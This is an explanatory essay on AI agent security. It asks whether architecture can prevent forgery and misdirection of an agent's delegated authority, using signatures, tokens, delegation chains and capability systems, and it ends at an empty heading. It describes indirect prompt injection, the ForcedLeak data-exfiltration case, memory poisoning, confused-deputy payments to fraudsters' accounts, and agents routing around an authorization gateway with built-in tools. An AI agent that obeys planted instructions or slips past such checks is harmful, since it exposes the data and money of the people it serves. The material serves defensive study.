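# Can architecture stop an AI agent's authority from being misdirected, or can approval and monitoring only limit the harm?

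## AI agents, delegated authority and two ways to abuse it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment services, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. An agent acts for a principal, which is the person, organisation or program in whose name it makes a request. To act, it needs permissions and usually credentials. A credential is a piece of data, such as a password or an access key, that a service accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. An agent's authority is the set of effects it can bring about with its permissions and credentials.

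An agent's authority can reach further than its list of permissions suggests. An assistant that is only permitted to edit a company's supplier list can still redirect money if the weekly payment run takes account numbers from that list.

An outsider can abuse this authority in two ways. Forgery means passing off a request as coming from a principal who never issued it. Misdirection means leading a genuine agent to use the authority it was given to do something its principal did not want. Engineers can prevent forgery by design if certain assumptions hold, but the extent to which any design can prevent misdirection is disputed.

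### From a request to an effect

Suppose Dana, an accounts manager, tells an AI assistant to pay this week's approved supplier invoices, one of them for 4,800 euros. The assistant can read her mailbox, look up supplier records and submit payment orders to the company's bank.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such an agent runs. The program keeps a context, a running record of everything the model needs for the task. At first the context holds only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets rules of behaviour. The program adds Dana's request and sends the whole context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for invoices. The program runs the tool, adds the tool's response to the context and sends the context back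 to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. In Dana's case, the assistant might search the mailbox, open an invoice, look up the supplier's record and submit a payment order for 4,800 euros before reporting back to her.

The model reaches the bank only through other code. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. Every payment therefore begins as a proposal with a few named fields, such as payee, account and amount.

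Developers can put a reference monitor at that point, a component outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes such a check without using the term, and gives sample rules for a procurement agent. The rules cap each invoice at 50,000 dollars, allow only vendors from an approved registry and require a person's consent above 10,000 dollars. When the agent in the example proposes to pay 1.2 million dollars, the checking code discards the proposal and no call reaches the payment service. The check does not depend on why the model proposed the payment. According to the article, the check must be conventional, deterministic software, because a second language model asked whether an action looks dangerous could be deceived in the same way as the first.

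### One stream of text

Ordinary programs handle different inputs separately. If a web form has a field for a customer's name, a well-built program treats whatever the customer types there only as a name. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which manage all their inputs in a single context memory, regardless of how trusted each input is.

The mixing happens when software prepares a conversation for the model. A chat program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the reference guide to a widely used software library for language models, the software then converts this list into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It often adds control tokens to mark where each role begins and ends, but the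 same layers of the neural network process these markers along with everything else. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt precedence over the user's request and both over retrieved text. Models may still fail to respect that order, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes.

A message's role does not always show who wrote its contents. In Anthropic's developer interface, a program returns the output of its tools to the model in a new "user" message, inside a block labeled as a tool result. An invoice from a stranger therefore reaches the model in the same kind of message as Dana's request, and the model has to rely on the block's label to tell them apart.

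*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but says they don't create a hard security boundary. An operating system, by comparison, has hardware to keep ordinary programs out of its core. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* report, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), told a 2026 conference that the problem remains unsolved at a fundamental level.

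A developer cannot solve this problem by making the agent ignore everything outsiders write, because the assistant has to read the invoice to learn what the company owes. Choi and colleagues compare instructions to a conventional program's code and retrieved material to its non-executable data, but add that the data still influences the agent's behaviour because it supplies the context for the model's decisions. The agent cannot do its job without some influence from untrusted text, so a defence has to distinguish the influence Dana wants from the influence she does not.

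### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to steer what the agent does. The user is honest, unlike in direct prompt injection, where a hostile user types the instruction into the ordinary user interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no legitimate authority to direct it. It credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of the attack, in 2023, across applications built on language models.

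Choi and colleagues state the most familiar form of the attack in a line of notation. Let *I* stand for the instructions in the context, and divide the remaining data into a trusted part, *D_T*, and an untrusted part, *D_U*. In an email, the mail service assigns the sender field, so that field counts as trusted, while anyone can write what they like in the subject and body. The attacker embeds some text, *D_A*, in the untrusted part. The attack succeeds when

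$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

where the double bar means "with the following text embedded in it". On the left is what really happened: the planted text sat in the body of an email. On the right is a situation that never occurred, in which the same text stood among the instructions. The attack works if the model's output is almost the same in both.

In their threat model, the list of what an attacker can and cannot do, the attacker can only write something that the agent will later retrieve. The attacker cannot alter the agent, the system prompt or the user's prompt, and the tools and outside services are honest and correctly built. Opportunities to write such text are common. For example, in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), a case study by the security vendor Blue41, Vissers and Van hamme report that a bank's assistant could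 mistake the description on an incoming transfer, which a third party writes, for an instruction.

A model can read a hostile instruction planted in text and still carry on with the user's task, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from a successful attack. A successful attack on an agent can do more than slant its answer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists unintended actions and the exposure of sensitive material among the possible results for agents that browse the web.

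Hostile material is plentiful, though the counts come from companies that sell protection against it. For its *Plug and Pray* report, the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open source components between July and October 2026 and flagged some of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the flagged MCP servers (programs that connect agents to tools) and 26% of the flagged agent skills (ready-made instructions for a type of task) contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions planted in a tool's own description). Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that a second vendor, ESET, scanned nearly 900,000 skills and classed just over 3,000 as malicious, about one in 300. Neither survey measured how often agents followed the hostile instructions.

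### The same payment, forged and misdirected

In case A, an outsider poses as Dana's assistant and sends the company's bank an order to pay 4,800 euros into the outsider's own account. The assistant has done nothing, and its log contains no such order. If the bank pays, it is because it could not tell the outsider's message from one of the assistant's. Whether the assistant issued the order is a fact about the past that the bank can check with signatures and tokens. An outsider could also attack one step earlier, by posing as Dana and sending the assistant a request.

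In case B, an emailed invoice for 4,800 euros appears to come from a supplier that Dana has approved, but the account number has been changed. The real assistant copies that number into a payment order and submits the order with its own credential. The bank correctly verifies that the order came from the assistant. The assistant has become what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program with its own permissions that is led to use them for a party who lacks them.

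Case B does not need a planted instruction, because the invoice could contain only ordinary invoice text with a false account number. It does not depend on AI either, since false payment details are a familiar method of accounts-payable fraud and can fool a human clerk too. Choi and colleagues warn that a model must not rely on untrusted data for sensitive decisions without proper validation. Validating the account number requires something to compare it with, which Dana's request does not provide. She asked for payment of "approved supplier invoices" and did not mention accounts, although she would have stopped the payment if she had noticed the change.

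The sample rules in the O'Reilly article would let the payment through. The supplier is in the vendor registry, the amount is well below the threshold for human approval, and no rule checks the account. A developer who had anticipated this fraud could add a rule that compares the account with the supplier's record. That would stop case B as described, if the record is correct and the assistant cannot change it.

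### Closed and bounded

A class of attack is closed if no attack of that class can succeed while a stated, checkable list of assumptions holds. It is bounded if attacks can still succeed, but their frequency or damage is limited. In case A, the assumptions might be that the bank refuses any order without valid proof of origin, that only the assistant can use its credential, and that the bank's checking software works correctly. If an outsider copies the credential from a badly protected file, the second assumption fails and a forged order will go through. The class still counts as closed, because the definition only covers situations where every assumption holds, but the company is no longer protected.

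A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. In case A, where the outsider writes directly to the bank, the base includes the bank's checking software and the place where the company stores the credential, but not the language model's judgement. Even if the model were very easy to mislead, the outsider's order would still fail, as long as the model's mistakes could not leak the credential.

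The word "checkable" rules out declaring planted instructions harmless simply by assuming that the model never follows them. That assumption puts the model's judgement in the trusted base, and a test in which the model resists 99 out of 100 attacks does not establish it. Such a test supports at most a bound on how often similar attacks succeed.

Even a simple assumption can fail unnoticed. The O'Reilly article describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. An attacker could plant instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent would send customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.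 The list worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that every domain on it still belonged to a trusted party. Checking the domain's registration would have exposed the mistake.

Bounds also rest on assumptions, and they must state which quantity they limit. A cap of 10,000 euros per payment limits the loss from one misdirected order, but ten orders of 4,800 euros would still cost Dana's company 48,000 euros. A weekly limit on the total would bound the loss for the week, provided that no payment can bypass the software that enforces it. The same software can close one class of attack and only bound another. If it checks every order and counts correctly, it prevents payments beyond the weekly limit, but payments to the wrong account can continue until the total reaches that limit.

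## Forged requests and why architecture can stop them

To reject the outsider's order in case A, the bank only has to check whether Dana's assistant issued it, which it can do with digital signatures. The assistant holds a private key that nobody else has, and the bank holds the matching public key. The assistant's software computes a signature from the private key and the text of the order, and the bank uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text.

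### The forgery game

Cryptographers define forgery as a game between an attacker and an honest signer. The signer generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, and publishes *pk*. The attacker chooses a message, receives the signer's genuine signature on it, chooses another message in light of that signature, and continues in this way for *q* messages. At the end the attacker must produce a message *m\** and a signature *σ\** such that

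$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m^*, \sigma^*) = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad m^* \notin \{m_1, \dots, m_q\}$$

The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on even one message that the signer never signed. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) presented a scheme that withstands this attacker. The game deliberately favors the attacker, since a real outsider would usually see only the orders that the assistant happened to send.

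An attacker can always guess, so the chance of winning is never zero. A scheme counts as secure if that chance is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time. Let *n* be the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial *p*, it falls below 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough. For example, an attacker who guesses at a 128-bit authentication code a billion times a second for a century has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the right value.

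Security proofs of this kind show that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is intractable. For Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, that problem was factoring large integers. If the problem is intractable, the result holds for every attacker within the computing limit, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

### Protecting a single order

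A secure signature scheme alone does not prevent case A. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing agents' actions back to a person's authorization, assumes an attacker who can intercept tokens, replay them in other sessions, modify them, and insert invented steps into a chain of delegation. Each of these attacks needs its own countermeasure.

The signature must cover the whole request. If it covered the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, an outsider could intercept a genuine order and change the account without invalidating the signature. Two different orders must also never produce the same bytes. If the software joined the fields without separators, account 1234 and amount 800 would become 1234800, and so would account 123 and amount 4800. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore requires an unambiguous encoding as well as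 unforgeable signatures. It also requires a collision-resistant hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text, computed so that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Copying is a separate problem from forgery, because a copied order still has a valid signature. A dishonest supplier who captured a genuine order for 4,800 euros could send it again and collect the money twice. The forgery game does not count this as a win, because the message is not new. To prevent it, the assistant includes a nonce, a value it uses only once, in each order, and the bank refuses any nonce it has already seen. Adding an expiry time lets the bank eventually discard old nonces. An expiry time alone is weaker, because a copy still works until the deadline. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, lists short-lived tokens as only a partial defence against this kind of replay.

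Many services accept a token instead of a signature on each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, describes a bearer token as one that the client can present without further proof of eligibility. Anyone who steals a bearer token can therefore use it too. A service accepts a token bound to its holder only from a caller who proves possession of the key named in the token. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) names two existing standards for this. With mutual TLS, the encrypted connection provides the proof, while with DPoP, the caller signs a small proof and sends it with the request.

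### Proving a chain of delegation

If Dana's assistant hands the payment to a specialised sub-agent, the bank has to establish that the sub-agent acts for the assistant and that the assistant acts for Dana.

Token exchange can represent an agent acting for Dana through impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the bank cannot distinguish the agent from Dana, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it represents her. To get a delegation token, the agent sends a token service a subject token, which identifies Dana, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. The service validates both and can issue a composite token that names both parties. Its "act" field identifies the current actor and can contain nested entries for earlier actors.

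The service signs the composite token as a whole, but the standard does not require a signature on each step of the history. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an anonymous, unreviewed note from February 2026 written with AI tools, describes how an attacker could exploit this. A compromised assistant could pair Dana's token with the credential of a reporting agent that has only ever worked for her colleague. Both inputs are genuine, so the service may issue a validly signed token for a delegation that never took place. Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, and a token can list who may act for its subject. The weakness therefore matters most where a company relies on the history for audits or approvals, or where the token service does not check that list. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) identify the same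 gap in their draft standard, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, noting that token exchange has no interoperable rules for validating a delegation path.

The direct remedy is for each delegator to sign its own step. Tallam (2026) proposes this in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* for a "composite principal", the whole sequence of parties through which authority has passed. Each signature covers the recipient's identity, the permissions, the time and the period of validity. It should also cover a hash of the preceding step, which Tallam's list of fields does not mention. Otherwise, if the assistant also works for Dana's colleague, someone could move a step that the assistant signed for the colleague into Dana's chain. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* tests for this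 kind of transplant, and for attempts to remove a middle step, insert a step with no valid parent or change an early step after later ones exist.

The security argument for a signed chain is based on the forgery game. *PCC* (2026) gives such an argument for delegable credentials, starting from a case where a verifier accepts a step that an honest signer never issued. If the signer never signed the step's hash, the attacker has forged a signature. If the signer signed that hash for a different message, the attacker has found a collision. The only other way to cheat is to open a cryptographic commitment, a sealed value, in two different ways. The scheme assumes that nobody can do any of these three things.

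Macaroons, an older token format, protect a chain with HMAC, a keyed checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier, and each holder can add a restriction *c*:

$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathit{id}), \qquad t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, c_i)$$

A holder passes on the list of restrictions with only the latest tag. To remove *c_i*, someone who receives *t_i* would need *t_{i-1}*, which they cannot compute from *t_i*. Recipients can therefore add restrictions to a macaroon but not remove them. The tags do not show who added each restriction, so a bank that must know who did still needs signed steps.

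### When the assumptions fail

With these parts in place, an outsider's order to the bank fails as long as the outsider can't break the cryptography, the keys stay secret, every request goes through the check, the checking code is correct, and the bank starts with the right public key for the assistant.

*AIP* provides no defence once an attacker holds an agent's private key, because the attacker can then sign as the agent. Tallam likewise argues that forging a step in a delegation chain requires forging a signature, so the remaining risk is a stolen signing key. The architecture therefore prevents forgery only if keys stay secret, which it does not ensure. The damage depends on whose key is stolen. A thief with Dana's key can create new delegations in her name, while a thief with the sub-agent's key can do only what the chain allows the sub-agent to do.

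Requests can also bypass the check. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected two agent programs to an external gateway meant to authorize their actions, but left their built-in file, shell and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without going through the gateway. Some services have no check at all. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication.

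Errors in the checking code are harder to notice, because the system appears to work. If a company ran several copies of a gateway, each with its own list of used nonces, a replayed message that one copy refuses would succeed at another. According to the note on chain splicing, CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID identity service, arose because a backend service accepted tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from. Jones and colleagues warn that if a token service does not authenticate its clients, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

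### A gateway beyond the agent's reach

Kodathala designed aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, on the assumption that an attacker may control everything the model reads. Its gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent cannot rewrite the gateway's rules. In the strongest configuration, the gateway also holds the passwords and keys for outside services and uses them only after approving a call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials for those services.

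If Dana used it, her software would compute an HMAC tag for each message she sent to the assistant. The tag covers her identity, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is outside a 300-second window, its tag is wrong or its nonce has been used before. When the assistant proposes a tool call, it must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up that message's sender and applies their permissions, so an email claiming that Dana has approved something does not change whose permissions apply.

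HMAC is faster than a public-key signature, but the gateway must hold the same secret as the user. The gateway could produce a valid tag itself, so its records cannot prove to an outside arbitrator that Dana sent a message.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios adapted from incidents with real agents. Among the fully tested models, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows immediately from the gateway's policy, which reserved the dangerous tools for owners, because the test treated the caller as someone without the owner's rights.

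A comparison on nine case studies shows more clearly how much checking the sender's identity helps. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked the details of each call but not the sender blocked four and missed five in which the attacker posed as someone else. Without a sender check, it could only allow or forbid a tool for everyone. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the result compares components rather than competing products.

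Results on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for testing agents under prompt injection, show a limit of identity checks. In the banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that two models made on an attacker's behalf, though neither model had completed an attack even without a defence. Kodathala attributes the blocks to a list of known payees rather than the identity check, which could not separate the planted instruction from the user because both had the same principal. Any system with the same list would have blocked those calls. The list also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

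According to Kodathala's threat model, the identity check is decisive when the attacker is a different principal from the active user, such as a colleague in a shared channel who claims the owner's authority. By itself, the check does not constrain an injection that takes effect under the active user's own authority. The tag covers Dana's message, "pay this week's approved supplier invoices", but not the account number the assistant later puts into the order.

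### How widely agent systems use these protections

The components are mature, but common agent software mostly leaves them out. In a gap analysis dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asked whether the surrounding system would still confine the agent to the authority it had received. They considered a confused deputy, a stolen or replayed token, an agent that acquires extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent, and derived eight requirements from these threats, including traceable delegation, tokens bound to their holders, fast revocation and enforcement outside the model.

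Three of the four systems the researchers examined, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP's authorization rules met some of them. For example, the rules restrict a token to one server, but they do not record delegation between agents. The researchers ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. They also compared nine identity and delegation standards, including token exchange and macaroons, and judged that no single standard covered all eight requirements.

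They then built a broker, a checkpoint that issues a new, narrower token at each delegation and verifies it on every tool call. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The second test mainly checks for programming errors. Correct code should accept none of the tokens, because even with a 128-bit tag, the chance that one of 200,000 random guesses would pass is about 2⁻¹¹⁰. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent had access to an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, the credential that identifies a running program. The researchers had stated in advance that they assumed nobody could do this.

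Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code or tested it with a live model. They report that the broker "blocked" the confused deputy, but it can block only misuse that goes beyond the agent's grant. It checks whether a token is genuine, current, presented by its holder and broad enough for the proposed call, and misuse within the grant passes all these checks.

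### A valid signature on an unwanted order

Case B, the invoice with the changed account number, falls within the grant. The assistant signs the payment order with its own key. The nonce is fresh, the token belongs to the assistant, and the delegation chain leads back to Dana.

The forgery game lets the attacker obtain genuine signatures on messages of the attacker's choice. The attacker wins only by producing a signature on some other message. The fraudster who alters an invoice does what the game permits, by getting the assistant to sign an order whose account number the fraudster chose. Because the assistant signed the order, it is not a forgery, and a proof that forgery is infeasible does not rule it out.

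A stronger signature scheme would not help. Suppose the supplier really had changed banks and sent Dana an honest invoice with the same new account number. The assistant could then issue a byte-for-byte identical order. The bank's check depends only on the public key, the order and the signature, so it must produce the same result in both cases, even though Dana wants only one of the payments. Signed payment mandates, which record what a user has authorized an agent to buy, have the same limit and can remain valid when a purchase no longer matches the user's intention.

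The assistant could add its reason to the order and sign that too. But a signature identifies who made a claim without preventing a false one, as *AIP* notes about agents' signed reports of their own results. The bank would learn which invoice the assistant had relied on, but someone would still have to check whether the supplier had sent it.

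## Misdirection of a genuine agent and its varieties

Programs misused genuine authority long before language models existed. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story explains the origin of the term "confused deputy" and describes a form of misdirection that has a complete fix.

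### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler write statistics about the use of language features to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

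The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer who had learned this name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer made the request to the compiler, and the compiler made the request to the operating system. Neither request was forged, so signatures on both would have been valid.

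Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would need an update whenever someone added a file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers granted the license. The rules for opening a file had also become complicated, with fourteen logical operators. Each new permission created holes in previously secure programs, and new restrictions broke legitimate ones.

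According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

### Ambient authority and the capability fix

A program uses ambient authority when it names only an object and an operation, and the system allows the action if any of the program's permissions covers it. The name carries no permission of its own, and anyone can learn or guess it. At Tymshare, the customer only had to supply the name of the billing file because the license already gave the program permission to access it.

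Dana's assistant has ambient authority over payments, because its credential covers any account number it puts into an order, whoever supplied that number.

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let the compiler specify which authority to use. Under the customer's authority, an attempt to open the billing file would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files. The engineers found no obvious way to generalize the change.

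Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and grant specified rights to it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output must supply a capability for the output file. Customers with no right to write to the billing file have no capability for it, and they can't send output there by typing its name. The compiler doesn't need to check anything, because whoever chooses the destination must also supply the right to write there. A customer who did hold a capability for the billing file could still destroy the records, but they would be abusing their own rights, not the compiler's.

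The fix relies on programmers deciding in advance which authority serves which purpose. Tymshare's programmers had written the code to send statistics to one file and debugging output to another, so the compiler never had to choose. An agent's model has to choose while it runs, after reading text from strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds that an agent's authority is spread over people, programs and services, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call.

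Surapani and colleagues conclude that under a strict capability discipline, untrusted content cannot cause an agent to use "unrelated authority", and the confused deputy cannot arise. None of the agent frameworks they review enforces such a discipline from end to end. The word "unrelated" also limits their conclusion, because if Dana asks the assistant to pay her invoices, it needs some right to pay, and a hostile invoice can still influence how it uses that right.

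### Four ways to misdirect an agent

Attacks on a genuine agent fall into at least four varieties, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

In cases of *borrowed rights*, the requester lacks a right that the agent has. Suppose Dana's company gives all its staff access to one shared assistant, which can read the payroll. An intern could ask it for everyone's salary. Hardy's compiler is another example, since the customer had no right to write to the billing file.

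With *planted instructions*, the requester has the necessary rights, but a third party determines the action through text the agent reads. For example, Dana asks for a summary of this week's invoices, and one of them contains an instruction for the assistant to forward her mailbox to an outside address. Dana may forward her own mail, but she didn't ask the assistant to do it.

*False values.* The requester wants the action, but one of its details is wrong. This is case B, in which the assistant pays a real invoice into a fraudster's account.

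*False claims.* The agent acts because it has accepted a false statement. Suppose company policy requires the finance director's consent for large payments, and an invoice for 30,000 euros is awaiting that consent. The supplier falsely says in an email that the director has agreed, and the assistant pays. The payee, account and amount in the payment order are all correct, and the only falsehood is in the assistant's reason for sending it.

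An attacker can combine these varieties, for example by planting an instruction that relies on a false claim. They are still worth separating because detecting each one requires different information. A system has to check the requester's permissions to detect borrowed rights. To detect planted instructions, it has to trace which text led to the action, or at least check whether the action belongs to the task. Detecting a false value requires comparing it with the true one, and detecting a false claim of approval requires finding out whether anyone approved.

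### Acting with the requester's rights

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition for borrowed rights formally. They represent permissions as a set *R* of pairs, in which the pair (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access or influence *b*. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user gets the agent to access a target for which

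$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

The user lacks permission to access the target, but the agent has it. In their example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for all salaries from an agent that has access.

An attack with borrowed rights requires that the pair (user, target) is not in *R*. Software outside the model can block such attacks by applying the requester's permissions to every action instead of the agent's, as Kodathala's gateway does. An action then reaches its target only if the pair is in *R*, so the attack fails whatever the model decides.

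This prevents this variety of misdirection under three main assumptions: the system identifies the requester correctly, *R* matches the permissions the company intends, and every action passes through the check. The signatures and tokens used against forgery can ensure the first. Any rights the agent needs for its own purposes, such as writing a log, must also stay out of the requester's reach, like the compiler's right to the statistics file in Hardy's solution.

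*R* must also have a separate entry for each operation. If a single entry for an employee and the bank covers both reading statements and sending payments, an employee who should only read statements can also have the agent send money.

The other three varieties don't meet the condition. People often use "confused deputy" more broadly than Siu and colleagues do, for any case where the party who gains from the misuse lacks the right. Case B fits this broader use, because the fraudster has no right to pay money out of the company's account. But the requester is Dana, not the fraudster, and the pair (Dana, bank) is in *R*. An assistant that acts with only Dana's rights can therefore pay the fraudster. It can also forward her mailbox in response to a planted instruction, and pay the 30,000 euros after a false claim of approval, unless the system itself enforces the policy on consent.

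#### Planted instructions

A company could try to extend the remedy by treating the writer of a planted instruction as the requester. An outsider has no rights at the bank, so any payment the outsider's text caused would fail. But the system would have to know which text caused the action. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that would identify which inputs worked as instructions, and another that would trace each input to its source. They describe the first as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and say that current methods give only coarse approximations.

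Such a rule would also block too much. Every supplier payment that Dana wants depends on an invoice from someone who has no rights at the bank. Siu and colleagues therefore count a planted instruction as an attack only if it also leads away from the user's task. Let *x* be an input that worked as an instruction, *L*(*x*) the set of its sources and *S_auth* the set of authenticated sources. An indirect prompt injection occurs when

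$$\exists\, s \in L(x) : s \notin S_{auth} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a, Tr, o) = 0$$

Here *H_a* is another ideal function, equal to 1 if the action *a* serves the user's objective *o*, given the record *Tr* of what the agent has done and seen, and 0 otherwise. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a stranger but serves a user who wants to cook, so it is harmless. An emailed instruction to send all customer data to an outside address does not serve a user who wanted a summary of the email.

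#### False values

The framework handles false values less well. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, while ordering ingredients for dinner, follows the text "use payment method ending in 9876" on the recipe page. They call this a violation even though the order serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose how to pay. Yet their full definition of a secure action excuses an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, so it would allow this order.

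The definition also allows data to flow from a source to a destination only if *R* permits it, and this condition might catch the order. But the list of ingredients comes from the same page. If the ingredients and the payment method go into the same order, a rule that looks only at source and destination must allow both or block both. Case B has the same problem because the assistant takes the amount and the account number from one invoice and sends them to one bank.

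One could instead make *H_a* stricter, so that an order with a payment method chosen by a stranger no longer counts as serving the user. This works for the recipe, since recipe pages have no legitimate reason to specify a payment method, but not for case B, since invoices normally state where to send the money. *H_a* also receives only the action, the record and the objective, so, like the bank's signature check, it cannot distinguish the fraudster's invoice from an identical one sent by a supplier who really had changed banks. To tell them apart, the assistant would need a fact that is not yet in the record, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call.

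#### False claims

The effect of a false claim depends on what it is about. Siu and colleagues describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and uses later. For example, a malicious document states that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights for all databases. The agent remembers this and later gives Alice data she may not see. This attack would fail if the agent acted with Alice's real rights and the system read *R* from a place the agent cannot change, because *R* would still contain no entry for Alice.

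In the other example, the agent stores a false note that a certain account is exempt from a service's call limit, and then makes too many calls. A permission check would not stop these calls if the user is allowed to use the service. It also would not stop a payment based on the director's invented consent, unless the company records approvals where the checking software can look them up. The software would then refuse the payment because the record is missing, however convincing the email is.

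### An instruction in the invoice inbox

Surapani and colleagues describe an attack that combines a planted instruction with careless delegation. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to do something else, such as forward data or start a payment. The agent delegates this to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction. A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. The service at the end of the chain can verify who called it, but it cannot detect that an email made the agent exceed what the user had delegated.

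The review calls this a confused deputy, but it meets Siu and colleagues' condition only if the user who asked for the summary lacks the right to pay invoices. If the user was an intern without that right, making the agent act with the intern's rights would stop the payment. Dana may pay invoices, so if she asked, the case does not meet the condition. An agent acting with her general rights could still make the payment, even though she had delegated only the right to read.

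A limit tied to the task would have stopped the payment in both cases. If the request had carried the read-only restriction, the sub-agent could not have paid anyone, even if both models had obeyed the planted text. The limit works because writing a summary requires no payments. But when Dana asks the assistant to pay her invoices, the task includes the right to pay, and an order to pay a false account number can fall within the limit.

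Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a failure of authorization, because the agent has permission to read an email but not to take instructions from it. On this view, the severity of an attack depends on the authority the agent has when it obeys, not on how cleverly the attacker wrote the text. This describes planted instructions well but fits false values less easily. An account number is not an instruction, and an assistant that may read an invoice in order to pay it is normally allowed to use the account number on it.

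The invoice path is an illustration and not an experiment, so it gives no indication of how often agents behave this way.

### A signed purchase the user did not want

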